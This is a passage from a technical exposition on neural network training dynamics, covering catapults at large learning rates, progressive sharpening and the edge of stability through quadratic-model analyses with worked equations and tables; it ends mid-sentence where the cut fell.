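The length of the plateau also depends on how many layers start small. If r layers start at scale ε and the others at ordinary scale, Rawal and DeWeese find the following escape times, leaving out constant factors:

| Layers that start small | Escape time | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ln(1/ε) | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1/ε | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 1/ε² | 100 | 10,000 |

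The escape time is logarithmic only with two small layers, where the leading term is quadratic. With three or four small layers, every term in the output contains at least that many small weights, so there is no quadratic term and the escape takes much longer.

*Neural Quadratic Forms* approximates deeper networks as a stack of quadratic forms. Two stacked forms closely matched a four-layer tanh network and a two-layer attention model that started with small weights, while a single form did not. But the stack's output has degree four in the weights, so the stack is no longer a quadratic model.

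The structure matrix can also vanish in a shallow network. *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) classifies activations by their first nonzero derivative at zero. For tanh this is the first derivative, but for x·tanh(x) it is the second, so σ′(0) = 0 and the leading term v(u·x)² is cubic in the weights. The structure matrix can also vanish for mixture-of-experts layers, which route each input to a few of many small networks. It depends on the gradient of each expert at zero weights, and that gradient is zero if the experts are two-layer networks without biases.

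Cubic terms can change which features the network learns first. Zhang and colleagues find that in two-layer linear networks, plateaus arise because weights grow faster along some directions in the data than others. In networks whose hidden units are quadratic in their inner weights, including a simplified form of attention, plateaus arise because some units happen to start with larger weights. If a weight grows at a rate proportional to its square, the time it takes to escape from a starting value ε is proportional to 1/ε. A unit that starts at 0.01 therefore escapes in about half the time of one that starts at 0.005, even if both could learn the same feature.

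ReLU networks need a different theory because the activation has a kink at zero. The output of one unit, v·max(0, u·x), quadruples when all its weights double, as a quadratic function would. But it equals v(u·x) when u·x is positive and zero otherwise, so no single matrix A(x) describes both cases. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) also treats ReLU separately from activations that are differentiable at zero.

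*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies the directions along which deep ReLU networks leave the region near zero weights. These directions are the counterpart of the Hessian's eigenvectors in smooth problems. Along the best such direction, the largest singular value of the weight matrix in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, so at least twice any other in layer 16. A preference for low rank can therefore appear without a structure matrix.

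Ziyin and colleagues list ReLU activations among the cases that need extra treatment, along with biases, normalisation layers and layers that apply a nonlinear function to the sum of their units' outputs. A bias on the output belongs to no unit and adds a linear term. A normalisation layer divides its inputs by their size, so shrinking the weights that feed into it barely changes its output, and an expansion in small weights no longer works. Most large language models use normalisation layers throughout.

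## Training at learning rates too large for a linear model

The plateaus and drops of the previous section appear even with very small training steps. Large steps reveal another difference between quadratic and linear models. A linear model diverges above the critical learning rate, which is two divided by the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel at the start of training. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, found that wide neural networks can converge at such rates. The loss grows exponentially for a while, the largest eigenvalue of the kernel drops, and then the loss comes back down. They called this the catapult effect.

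When the learning rate is too large for a linear model, its loss cannot recover after rising because its kernel never changes. The loss can recover only if the kernel shrinks during training, and adding a fixed quadratic term to the model is enough to make it shrink.

### Two equations for one training example

The simplest case is a two-layer linear network with m hidden units and a single training example, with input 1 and target 0. If the lists a and b hold the weights of the two layers, the output and the kernel are

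f = (1/√m) Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ

K = (|a|² + |b|²)/m

This is the earlier example f = uv with m pairs of weights instead of one. The residual is f itself, so a step of gradient descent replaces a with a − (ηf/√m)b, and b with b − (ηf/√m)a. Multiplying out the new weights gives

f′ = (1 − ηK + η²f²/m) f

K′ = K − (ηf²/m)(4 − ηK)

Both updates are exact. We can simplify them by tracking v = ηK, the learning rate times the kernel, and u = η²f²/m, which is the loss multiplied by 2η²/m. (These have nothing to do with the weights u and v of earlier sections.) Squaring the first update and rescaling both gives

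u′ = (1 − v + u)² u

v′ = v − u(4 − v)

The width m no longer appears in the equations and affects only the starting point. Since f and K are of order 1 at the start, v starts at order 1 and u at order 1/m.

Suppose training starts at u = 0.001 and v = 3, as it would for a network with 2,250 hidden units, a starting output of 1 and a starting kernel of 2, trained at a learning rate of 1.5. The critical learning rate for this network is 1. The last column of the table is 1 − v + u, the factor by which the next step multiplies the output.

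| Step | u | v | Next factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 3.00 | −2.00 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 3.00 | −2.00 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 3.00 | −1.98 |
| 3 | 0.062 | 2.98 | −1.92 |
| 4 | 0.229 | 2.92 | −1.69 |
| 5 | 0.651 | 2.67 | −1.02 |
| 6 | 0.672 | 1.80 | −0.13 |
| 7 | 0.011 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.005 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

For the first few steps, u is too small to affect v. The output changes sign and roughly doubles in magnitude at every step, as it would in a diverging linear model. By step 4, u is large enough to reduce v noticeably. At step 6 the loss peaks at 672 times its starting value, but v has fallen below 2, and the next step removes more than 98% of the loss. Training then converges normally. v settles at about 0.24, so the kernel ends 92% smaller than it began.

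The loss must eventually fall because the kernel is a sum of squares and cannot be negative. While v is below 4, each step lowers v by u(4 − v). Starting from v = 3, each step lowers it by at least u, so the values of u over training sum to at most 3, and u must shrink to zero. It can stay near zero only if the factor 1 − v lies between −1 and 1, so v ends at 2 or less, unless a step lands exactly on the target. Lewkowycz and colleagues use a similar argument to rule out divergence.

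### Three ranges of learning rate

The behaviour depends on where v starts. The following runs all begin at u = 0.001.

| Starting v | Peak loss ÷ starting loss | Final kernel ÷ starting kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 2.5 | 166 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 672 | 0.08 |
| 3.5 | 1,628 | 0.08 |
| 4.1 | Diverges | Diverges |

When v starts below 2, the loss falls from the first step and the kernel barely changes, which is lazy training. When v starts between 2 and 4, there is a catapult. When v starts above 4, the term u(4 − v) is negative, so a growing loss makes the kernel grow, and a larger kernel makes the loss grow faster. In the run that starts at v = 4.1, the kernel is nearly 18 times its starting size after seven steps. The largest usable learning rate for this network is therefore twice the critical rate, or 4/K₀, where K₀ is the starting kernel.

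While u is small, each step multiplies it by about (v − 1)². From v = 3, u takes about five steps to climb from 1/m to order 1 when m is a thousand, and about ten when m is a million. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the width, and Lewkowycz and colleagues expect the catapult to happen within the first 100 steps or so in practical networks. The peak loss grows in proportion to the width. In experiments with ReLU networks, Zhu and colleagues also found that wider networks had a higher peak loss, but width had no visible effect on the size of the final kernel.

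Catapults are consistent with the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which the kernel never changes, because that theory fixes the number of steps while the width grows. In that limit, the loss is still climbing when training stops, so the network looks like a diverging linear model. If the number of steps instead grows with the logarithm of the width, the catapult happens at any width. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) compares the change at the critical learning rate to a phase transition, because it becomes sharper as the width increases.

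Zhu and colleagues point out that the range of catapult learning rates doesn't narrow as a network gets wider, even though the network gets closer to linear. A wide network is nearly linear only within a fixed distance of its starting weights, and a catapult takes the weights outside that region. To shrink the kernel by a fixed fraction, the weights have to travel a distance of order √m, compared with order 1 in lazy training.

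The size of the final kernel measures the curvature of the loss at the solution. Lewkowycz and colleagues were interested in an old proposal that flat minima, where the curvature is low, give better predictions on new data. Earlier work had attributed flat minima to the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step, but the catapult leads to them without noise. A linear model can't reach a flatter minimum because its squared loss has the same curvature everywhere.

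Lewkowycz and colleagues saw the three ranges in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained with squared loss. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was highest in the catapult range. But every run in that comparison had the same number of steps, so the runs with small learning rates may have done worse partly because they had made less progress. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) reports that a catapult also occurs with losses other than squared loss, in linear networks trained as classifiers with logistic and exponential losses, under conditions on how separable the classes are.

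### Theorems for the quadratic model of a ReLU network

A two-layer linear network is already a quadratic model. Zhu and colleagues extended the analysis to the second-order Taylor model of a two-layer ReLU network, in which each unit stays on or off for a given input, as it was at the start. For one training example with target y, they let u measure the squared residual instead of the squared output, and replaced 1/m with |x|²/(md), where d is the input dimension. If g is the model's output and w = η²(g − y)y|x|²/(md), the equations become

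u′ = (1 − v + u + w)² u

v′ = v − u(4 − v) − 4w

The new term w is of order √(u/m). It is negligible near the peak, where u is of order 1, because the output is far larger than the target. It matters only while the loss is small, when it can slightly increase or decrease the kernel.

The theorems cover full-batch gradient descent on squared loss. The inner weights start as standard Gaussian numbers and the outer weights as +1 or −1. The width must be much larger than the input dimension and the number of examples, and the inputs and targets must not grow with the width. With one training example, the following then holds with high probability over the starting weights:

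| Learning rate times starting kernel | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | The loss falls exponentially, and the kernel changes by about 1/m |
| Between 2 and 4 | The loss climbs to at least order m(ηK₀ − 2)²/log m, then falls back to order 1 |
| Above 4 | The loss diverges |

The theorems don't cover a narrow band of width order (log m)/√m around each boundary. Zhu and colleagues also show that training has stable fixed points only where the loss is zero and the kernel is below 2/η.

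With several training examples, the proof requires every input to be a single number. A ReLU unit without a bias is then on either for all positive inputs or for all negative ones, so the two groups of examples do not interact. The kernel has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, λ₁ and λ₂, one for each group, and each group almost exactly follows the equations for a single example. If λ₁ is the larger eigenvalue, a learning rate between 2/λ₁ and 2/λ₂ causes a catapult only in the first group. If 2/λ₂ is less than 4/λ₁, a rate between these two values causes a catapult in both groups.

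This setting is very restricted, since the model can only fit one slope to the positive inputs and another to the negative inputs, and any remaining error stays the same throughout training. But the predictions were accurate in a test with 128 examples and a width of 5,000, where the two critical learning rates were 0.37 and 0.39. Between those rates, only the larger eigenvalue fell, and above 0.39 both did. The ReLU network behaved almost the same way.

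With several training examples, a catapult can reduce the kernel's largest eigenvalue relative to the others, and this changes which errors shrink fastest. No theorem covers real images, but Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks on 128 images and measured the error along the kernel's top eigenvector. This component accounted for almost the entire spike in the loss, both in the networks and in their quadratic models.

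Catapults happen in quadratic models even though the matrix ψ(x) stays fixed during training, so they do not require a network's second derivatives to change. Zhu and colleagues also saw catapults in a quadratic model that did not come from a network. It had 100 weights, a nonzero linear term and a diagonal ψ whose entries they set randomly to +1 or −1.

### Weights that shrink when the loss is large

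Meltzer and Liu (2023), in *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets*, found an argument that covers more models. They start with a quadratic model that has no linear term, z = (ζ/2)θᵀψθ, and train it on one example with target 0. Doubling the weights quadruples the output, which implies that θ·∇z = 2z. A step of gradient descent moves the weights by −ηz∇z, so their squared length becomes

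|θ′|² = |θ|² − ηz²(4 − ηK)

The term −4ηz² comes from the part of the step that points towards zero weights, where the output is zero. The term η²z²K is the squared length of the step. As long as ηK is below 4, the first term is larger in magnitude and the weight vector gets shorter. The loss then cannot diverge, since a short weight vector cannot produce a large output.

It is not enough for ηK to start below 4, because the kernel can grow even while the weights shrink, if they turn towards directions in which ψ has large eigenvalues. To rule this out, Meltzer and Liu use the bound K ≤ C|θ|², where C is ζ² times the largest eigenvalue of ψ². Suppose that

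η < 4/(C|θ₀|²)

where θ₀ is the list of starting weights. Then ηK is below 4 at the first step, so the weights shrink. The same bound now holds with room to spare at the second step, and so on for the rest of training. If this limit is above the critical rate 2/K₀, there is a range of learning rates with a guaranteed catapult. For typical random weights, such a range exists when the largest eigenvalue of ψ² is less than twice the average one.

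With a linear term, the argument needs the extra condition ψφ = 0, and it tracks |θ|² + (φ·θ)²/|φ|² instead of the squared length alone. The sufficient condition becomes

η < 4/(2|φ|² + C[|θ₀|² + (φ·θ₀)²/|φ|²])

For example, in a two-layer linear network with a trainable bias added to its output, the condition reduces to η < 4/(K₀ + 1) if the bias starts at zero. The starting kernel K₀ is typically about 3, so catapults are guaranteed for ηK₀ between 2 and 3.

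The first argument also works for some networks that are not quadratic models. One example is a two-layer network whose activation multiplies positive numbers by a slope a₊ and negative numbers by a positive slope a₋ no larger than a₊. The activation has a kink at zero, but doubling all the weights still quadruples the output, so the squared length of the weights, |θ|², follows the same equation. The kernel is at most a₊²|θ|²/m, which gives the condition η < 4m/(a₊²|θ₀|²). For typical starting weights, ηK₀ must therefore be below 2(1 + a₋²/a₊²). This limit is 4 if the slopes are equal, which makes the network linear, and 2.5 if a₋ is half of a₊.

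For a ReLU activation, a₋ is zero and the limit drops to 2, so the guaranteed range vanishes. This happens because about half the hidden units are off for a single input. Their weights never change, and they count towards |θ|² but not towards the kernel. By leaving those units out, Meltzer and Liu raised the limit to 4/K₀ for a ReLU network with one training example and a one-dimensional input. Zhu and colleagues found the same limit for the network's quadratic model.

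All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The experiments by Meltzer and Liu show how cautious they are:

| Model | ηK₀ guaranteed up to | Converged up to |
|---|---|---|
| No linear term, eigenvalues of ψ between 1 and 2 in size | 2.3 | 4 |
| Activation slopes 1 and ½, one example | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Activation slopes 1 and ½, 32 random examples | 2.25 | 4 |

In the last row, K₀ is the largest eigenvalue of the starting kernel. The conditions are too strict because they ensure that the weights shrink at every step, while convergence only requires them to stay bounded. With several training examples, the rigorous version for quadratic models often gives a learning-rate limit below the critical rate, so it doesn't guarantee convergence above that rate. Meltzer and Liu conjecture a less strict version, which assumes that the kernel's top eigenvector hardly turns before the loss peaks.

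Where the argument applies and the target is 0, a large learning rate has an effect similar to weight decay, because it shrinks the weights without an explicit penalty. With other targets, it shrinks them reliably only while the loss is large.

### Test performance of the three models

A quadratic model can have catapults and still make different predictions from the network. Zhu and colleagues compared ReLU networks with their linear and quadratic Taylor models on new data. They trained all three over a range of learning rates and recorded the lowest test loss each reached during training.

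Below the critical learning rate, the network, the quadratic model and the linear model had nearly identical test losses. Above it, the linear model diverged, while the network and the quadratic model reached lower test losses than at any rate below it and kept improving over a range of higher rates. The same pattern appeared in networks with tanh and Swish activations, and in three-layer ReLU networks trained on only 100 examples.

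The main experiments used hidden layers with a width of 5,000 for fully connected networks and 1,000 for convolutional ones. Quadratic models of this size are expensive to train, so the training sets were tiny. There were 2,000 test examples in each task, and each result is an average over five runs. The plots of best test accuracy that Zhu and colleagues include in their appendix cover roughly these ranges, for all three models and all learning rates together:

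| Task | Network | Training examples | Range of best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Fully connected | 128 | 55–75% |
| News topics (AG News) | Fully connected | 128 | 78–84% |
| Spoken digits (FSDD) | Fully connected | 256 | 56.5–59% |
| Airplanes or birds (CIFAR-2) | Fully connected | 256 | 75–78.5% |
| Airplanes or birds (CIFAR-2) | Convolutional | 256 | 74–78% |
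| House numbers, 0 or 2 (SVHN) | Convolutional | 256 | 77–80% |

The benefit of a large learning rate cannot be much greater than the width of each range. That width is at most about four percentage points on four of the six rows, and under three on the spoken digits. Choosing the best point in each run by test loss also makes every model look somewhat better than it would in practice.

These results support using the quadratic model to predict whether a higher learning rate will help a network, but they don't show that the model captures what networks learn from full-sized datasets. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether quadratic models trained at large rates learn useful representations of the data, and which properties of the changed kernel explain the better test results.

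### ReLU networks above the quadratic limit

At still higher learning rates, the quadratic model stops matching the network. The quadratic model of a two-layer ReLU network diverges when the learning rate exceeds about 4 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the starting kernel. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that real ReLU networks converge up to about 12 divided by that eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is 2, the critical rate is 1, the quadratic model converges up to about 2, and the network converges up to about 6. The 12 is an empirical figure that depends strongly on the activation but only weakly on the rest of the architecture.

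Meltzer and Liu looked for a change in behaviour at 4 by training a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 128 training images and 2,115 test images. Below about 4, the norm of the weights decreased during training. Above 4, the norm underwent large increases, and at high enough rates it ended higher than it started. A similar network trained to tell T-shirts from trousers showed the same change, with especially strong growth above 6.

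The growth in the weights follows from the equation for |θ|², which also describes two-layer ReLU networks while the output is much larger than the targets. When ηK is above 4, each step increases |θ|. The quadratic model then usually diverges, but units in a real ReLU network can also switch off and stop contributing to the kernel.

Meltzer and Liu found that sparsity rose with the learning rate in the catapult range, on handwritten digits, clothing and photographs. They defined sparsity as the fraction of hidden units that output zero for an input, averaged over all inputs. The networks still classified new images well despite their larger weight norms, and Meltzer and Liu conjecture that sparsity is the reason. They did not vary sparsity at a fixed learning rate, so large steps could cause the sparsity and the accuracy separately.

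Switching units off can also stop a network from learning. In a run with one training example (input 4, target 2), every unit switched off when the learning rate times the starting kernel reached about 4.5. The kernel fell to zero, so gradient descent could no longer change the network. According to Meltzer and Liu, Lewkowycz and colleagues had not seen this collapse on one example until the product reached about 12. Three-layer networks also diverged at lower learning rates than two-layer ones. The upper limit for ReLU networks therefore seems to vary with the data and the depth, and nobody has yet proved that they can converge when the product is between 4 and 12.

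## Rising curvature and the edge of stability

The catapults in the previous section happen when the learning rate is above the critical rate from the start. Most training begins below the critical rate, where a linear model would converge smoothly. But in neural networks, the curvature of the loss tends to rise during training until the learning rate is too large for smooth convergence. Training then neither diverges nor settles down. A quadratic model can reproduce both the rising curvature and this later behavior, though some of the details differ from those in real networks.

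### Curvature rises to 2/η and stays there

Curvature here means the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss, not of the output. Most papers on the subject call it sharpness. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) measured it while training networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step.

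One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units and learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images under squared loss. At a learning rate of η = 0.01, the curvature climbed to 2/η = 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the Hessian's top eigenvector, a little further each time, as they would on a loss with a fixed curvature above 200. The loss spiked about 215 steps later. But training did not diverge, and the loss kept falling over the long run, with many short rises, while the curvature stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues called the rise in curvature progressive sharpening, and the regime after it the edge of stability.

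In another test, they cut the learning rate from η = 2/200 to 2/300 after a network had reached the edge, which raised the limit from 200 to 300. The curvature immediately started rising again and stopped at 300. So something keeps pushing the curvature up throughout training, and the large steps hold it down.

The same pattern appeared across architectures and tasks. With standard momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, the curvature limit is (2 + 2β)/η. With cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, the curvature typically drops at the end of training. In one run, a VGG image classifier was trained in steps small enough to avoid the edge, and its curvature rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. A learning rate of 0.3 would be just small enough for stability at the start of that run, but staying stable throughout would require a rate under 0.0009.

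Cohen and colleagues saw less sharpening in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) lists dataset size, depth and batch size as the key factors, with sharpening increasing as each grows. It leaves out width because the evidence conflicts.

The rise is closely related to feature learning. Under squared loss, if fᵢ is the output on example i, the loss Hessian is

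∇²L = Σᵢ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ + Σᵢ rᵢ∇²fᵢ

The first sum has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the tangent kernel on the training data, and the second goes to zero as the residuals do. When the residuals are small, the curvature can rise only if the kernel's largest eigenvalue rises, which cannot happen in a linear model. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) also connects sharpening to changes in what the network represents.

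### A quadratic model with two weights

Agarwala and colleagues looked for the simplest quadratic model with this behaviour. They found it with one training example, a target of 0 and two weights:

z = ½(ω₁θ₁² + ω₂θ₂²)

The numbers ω₁ and ω₂ are the eigenvalues of ψ. The output z is also the residual, and the kernel is K = ω₁²θ₁² + ω₂²θ₂². A gradient descent step multiplies each weight θᵢ by 1 − ηωᵢz, so a weight grows if its eigenvalue and the residual have opposite signs.

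With eigenvalues 1 and −1, this is the model f = uv in rotated coordinates. When the target is 0 and the kernel is below 4/η, the kernel can only fall, as in the catapults above. A nonzero target allows it to rise, but Agarwala and colleagues still found no group of starting points whose kernel begins far from 2/η and ends close to it. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) similarly reports that two-layer networks and matrix factorisation can converge from a high curvature but often finish further below 2/η than deep networks do.

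The behaviour changes when the eigenvalues are 1 and −ε, with ε small. Take ε = 0.1, η = 1, θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = 4.9. The kernel starts at about a quarter of the limit:

| Step | Residual z | ηK |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.075 | 0.49 |
| 1 | −0.418 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 0.204 | 2.34 |
| 3 | −0.228 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 0.162 | 2.24 |
| 13 | −0.076 | 1.79 |
| 14 | 0.064 | 2.04 |
| End | 0 | 1.92 |

The kernel rises past 2 in two steps. The residual then changes sign at every step, and the loss is higher at step 3 than at step 2. As the oscillation dies away, the kernel settles just below 2. If θ₂ starts at 5.48, the kernel ends at about 1.94. If θ₂ starts at 3.16, the kernel never reaches 2 and ends at 0.95. The edge therefore limits the kernel in runs where it would otherwise have ended above 2.

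The second weight makes this possible. Suppose the residual alternates between z₁ and z₂, which have opposite signs. For θ₁ to return to the same value every two steps, we need (1 − ηz₁)(1 − ηz₂) = 1, or η(z₁ + z₂) = η²z₁z₂. The average residual is therefore slightly negative. Over the same two steps, θ₂ is multiplied by

(1 + εηz₁)(1 + εηz₂) = 1 + ε(1 + ε)η²z₁z₂

This is less than 1, so θ₂ shrinks for as long as the oscillation lasts. At zero loss the kernel equals ε(1 + ε)θ₂², so it falls with θ₂ until it is low enough for the oscillation to die out. When ε is small, the kernel falls slowly and stops soon after it drops below 2/η. When the eigenvalues are equal in size, θ₂ changes as fast as θ₁, and the kernel can drop far below 2/η in a few steps, as in a catapult.

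Agarwala and colleagues prove that, if ε is small enough, there is a region of starting weights and a range of learning rates for which the final kernel lies below 2/η by an amount of order ε. They also calculate the offset. Looking at every second step removes the rapid sign changes. Let g be the gap ηK − 2, corrected for the size of the oscillation, and measure z in units of 1/η. To lowest order,

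z(t+2) − z(t) = 2gz

g(t+2) − g(t) = −(8g + 4ε)z²

The gap stops changing when g = −ε/2, and z then decays slowly to zero. The predicted final kernel is therefore (2 − ε/2)/η. For the example above, this gives 1.95, slightly more than the actual values of 1.92 and 1.94, because the formula assumes that ε is very small and that the oscillation lasts long enough for g to settle.

### Random models and the size of the residuals

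The two-weight model shows this behaviour only with carefully chosen eigenvalues. To test whether the behaviour is more general, Agarwala and colleagues varied the size of the starting residuals in the random models described earlier, which have many weights and training examples.

When such a model trains in very small steps, the largest kernel eigenvalue starts with an average slope of zero, since a random ψ is as likely to lower it as to raise it. Its second derivative in time is positive on average and equals σ² times the eigenvalue, where σ is the typical size of a starting residual and the model's second derivatives with respect to its weights have variance 1. Doubling the residuals quadruples this initial acceleration. Larger residuals make the weights, and therefore the features, move faster.

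Training at a finite learning rate gave three outcomes. With small residuals, the curvature hardly changed and the model behaved almost like a linear one. With larger residuals, the curvature rose and typically settled near 2/η, while the loss went up and down on its way to zero. When the residuals and starting gradients were both large, training diverged. The second outcome appeared when the η² term in the output's update was about as large as the linear term. The experiments covered several model sizes, with 100 random starts for each setting. None of these models had layers or activations, so neither progressive sharpening nor the edge of stability requires the structure of a neural network.

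In practice, networks train on small random batches of data, and their curvature rises less. Agarwala and Pennington (2024), in *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability*, analysed this effect in the same random quadratic model. With smaller batches, the curvature at first rose faster but levelled off sooner, and the noise held back the largest eigenvalues most. They also found a second stability limit, caused by the noise. When all the eigenvalues are far below 2/η, training on batches of B examples reaches this limit roughly when

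η × (average of K(x, x) over the training data) / (2B) = 1

This limit depends on the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues, not just on the largest. In the paper's experiments on networks trained with small batches, a more exact version of the left-hand side settled near 1, even though the largest eigenvalue stayed below 2/η.

### Tests on networks trained on CIFAR-10

Agarwala and colleagues compared their theory with a tanh network trained like the one described above. They tracked the kernel's largest eigenvalue λ₁ and the component z₁ of the residuals along the corresponding eigenvector.

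In several respects the network behaved like a quadratic model. The second derivatives of its outputs, combined along the top eigenvector, formed a matrix whose eigenvalues barely shifted between steps 3,200 and 3,900, a period that includes the onset of the edge of stability. These second derivatives were also much larger along the top eigenvector than along a random direction. As in the two-weight model, the change in z₁ over two steps closely matched 2gz₁, where g = ηλ₁ − 2. The ratio of the second-order to the linear contribution to z₁ was small while the curvature was rising and reached order 1 just before the curvature first fell.

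The gap g did not follow the simple theory. It tended to fall when z₁ was large, but no simple formula in g and z₁ described its changes. λ₁ also crossed 2/η several times, while the two-weight model approaches this limit from above only once, ignoring step-to-step oscillation.

The nearly constant eigenvalues suggest, but do not prove, that a quadratic model is accurate here. They describe only one combination of the second derivatives over 700 steps, and a matrix's eigenvectors can rotate while its eigenvalues stay the same. A more direct test is to train the second-order Taylor model and compare its run with the network's. Agarwala and colleagues did this on a smaller task, distinguishing two CIFAR-10 classes using 5,000 images. Their network had two hidden layers of 256 units and a smooth activation similar to tanh.

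| Taylor model | Agreement with the network | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Second order, around the initial weights | Loss matches for about 1,000 steps, and early curvature is close | Misses the sharpening and the edge of stability |
| Second order, around weights close to the edge | Captures the first crossing of 2/η and the shape of the first peak in z₁ | The peak can come too early, and later oscillations have the wrong size and period |
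| Third order, around weights close to the edge | Improves the size and period of the oscillations | Still misses quantitative features |

In both the network and the later quadratic expansion, λ₁ eventually alternated between two values, one above 2/η and one below, with an average slightly below 2/η. In the two-weight model, λ₁ also finishes slightly below 2/η. A quadratic model can therefore describe how a network enters the edge of stability, provided that the expansion is taken when the network has almost reached it.

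### How oscillations reduce the curvature

The two-weight model has a particular mechanism that stops the curvature from rising. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found a general one that applies to almost any smooth loss. If S is the curvature and u the top eigenvector of the loss Hessian, the gradient of the curvature is

∇S = ∇³L(u, u)

This is the third derivative of the loss with two of its three slots filled by u, and it also appears in the Taylor series of the gradient. If the weights are displaced by x along u, the gradient of the loss contains the term ½x²∇S. This term points in the same direction whether x is positive or negative, so as the weights swing from side to side, every step also moves them towards lower curvature.

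Damian and colleagues reduce this to two equations. If g is now η times the curvature minus 2, then

x(t+1) ≈ −(1 + g)x(t)

g(t+1) ≈ g(t) + η²(α − ½βx(t)²)

Here α = −∇L·∇S measures how strongly gradient descent raises the curvature, and β = |∇S|² measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it. While x is small, the curvature rises. Once g is positive, x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the curvature starts to fall, and once it drops below the limit, x shrinks and the cycle begins again. Over two steps, x changes by about 2gx, the same rule Agarwala and colleagues observed for z₁.

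These are also the equations of a predator–prey cycle. In a continuous version with α = β = 1, the steady displacement is about 1.4. If x starts at 0.1 with the curvature at the limit, x climbs to about 3.8 before it falls. Smaller starting displacements give larger swings, because the curvature has more time to rise before the oscillation can push it down.

Between swings, the weights make progress in the other directions. Damian and colleagues show that the weights stay close to the path of a constrained method that lowers the loss but projects each step back to where the curvature is at most 2/η. This explains why the loss falls over the long run despite short-term rises. Their theorem covers a limited number of steps, of order 1/(η√α), and assumes that only one eigenvalue is near the limit and that α is positive.

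The predictions closely matched the loss and curvature of a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer, all trained with squared loss. In some other runs, especially with logistic loss, the fourth derivative of the loss was too large for the theory, and accurate predictions required a more general version of the equations.

### Derivatives of the loss and derivatives of the output

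Since self-stabilisation uses the cubic term of the loss, we might expect it to require a model that is cubic in its weights. It doesn't. For squared loss on one example, L = ½r², and the target is fixed, so ∇r = ∇f. Differentiating once gives ∇L = r∇f, and differentiating again gives ∇²L = ∇f⊗∇f + r∇²f, where ⊗ multiplies every component of one factor by every component of the other. The third derivative, with subscripts for derivatives with respect to individual weights, is

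Lᵢⱼₖ = fᵢfⱼₖ + fⱼfᵢₖ + fₖfᵢⱼ + r fᵢⱼₖ

The first three terms are the same product with its indices in different orders. If Sym averages over all orderings,

∇³L = 3 Sym(∇f⊗∇²f) + r∇³f

In a quadratic model, ∇³f is zero but ∇f⊗∇²f generally isn't. Its loss therefore has a cubic term, made from the effective feature and the matrix ψ. The part it lacks is r∇³f. With several training examples, we add up these expressions over the examples. The table gives the same split for each order:

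| Derivative of the loss | Part that a quadratic model keeps | Part that it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Second | ∇f⊗∇f + r∇²f | None |
| Third | 3 Sym(∇f⊗∇²f) | r∇³f |
| Fourth | 3 Sym(∇²f⊗∇²f) | 4 Sym(∇f⊗∇³f) + r∇⁴f |

In a linear model, ∇²f is zero, so all derivatives of the loss beyond the second are zero and the model cannot self-stabilise. A quadratic approximation to the loss also lacks these higher derivatives, so it predicts that training will diverge as soon as the curvature passes 2/η.

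The two-weight model shows the effect of the cubic term. At zero loss, u points along ∇f, and the part of ∇S perpendicular to u is 2|∇f| times the perpendicular part of ψu. Because ψ multiplies the two weights by different factors, 1 and −ε, ψu is not parallel to u. The resulting force makes θ₂ shrink during the oscillation.

That model has only one residual, however, and once that residual oscillates around zero, nothing pushes the curvature back up. In a network trained on thousands of examples, the residuals along other directions can keep α positive. This would explain why the curvature of the CIFAR-10 network crossed the limit repeatedly.

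The missing part of the third derivative, r∇³f, is proportional to the residual, so it matters most early in training. The missing fourth-derivative term 4 Sym(∇f⊗∇³f) does not vanish when the model fits the data, and it affects the size of the oscillations. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) gives a simple example with one weight w and the loss ½Sw² − ¼Qw⁴, where S is the curvature at w = 0 and Q is positive. This loss has no cubic term at w = 0, but an oscillation can still settle at a fixed size, with w² = (S − 2/η)/Q. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (Litman, 2026) shows that in general the size of a small steady oscillation around a minimum depends on both the third and fourth derivatives of the loss.

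A quadratic expansion of the output around a point with zero residuals therefore gives the loss the right third derivative there, but generally the wrong fourth derivative. A third-order expansion corrects the fourth derivative too. This fits the tests on the two-class network, where the third-order expansion matched the size and period of the oscillations more closely. The remaining errors could come from higher derivatives or from residuals that were not yet zero.

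### Central flows and later theory

The equations of Damian and colleagues become hard to use when several eigenvalues reach the limit together, which is common in practice. The oscillations then interact, and their exact course is often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid this problem by predicting only the average path of the weights. With one eigenvalue at the limit, their central flow is

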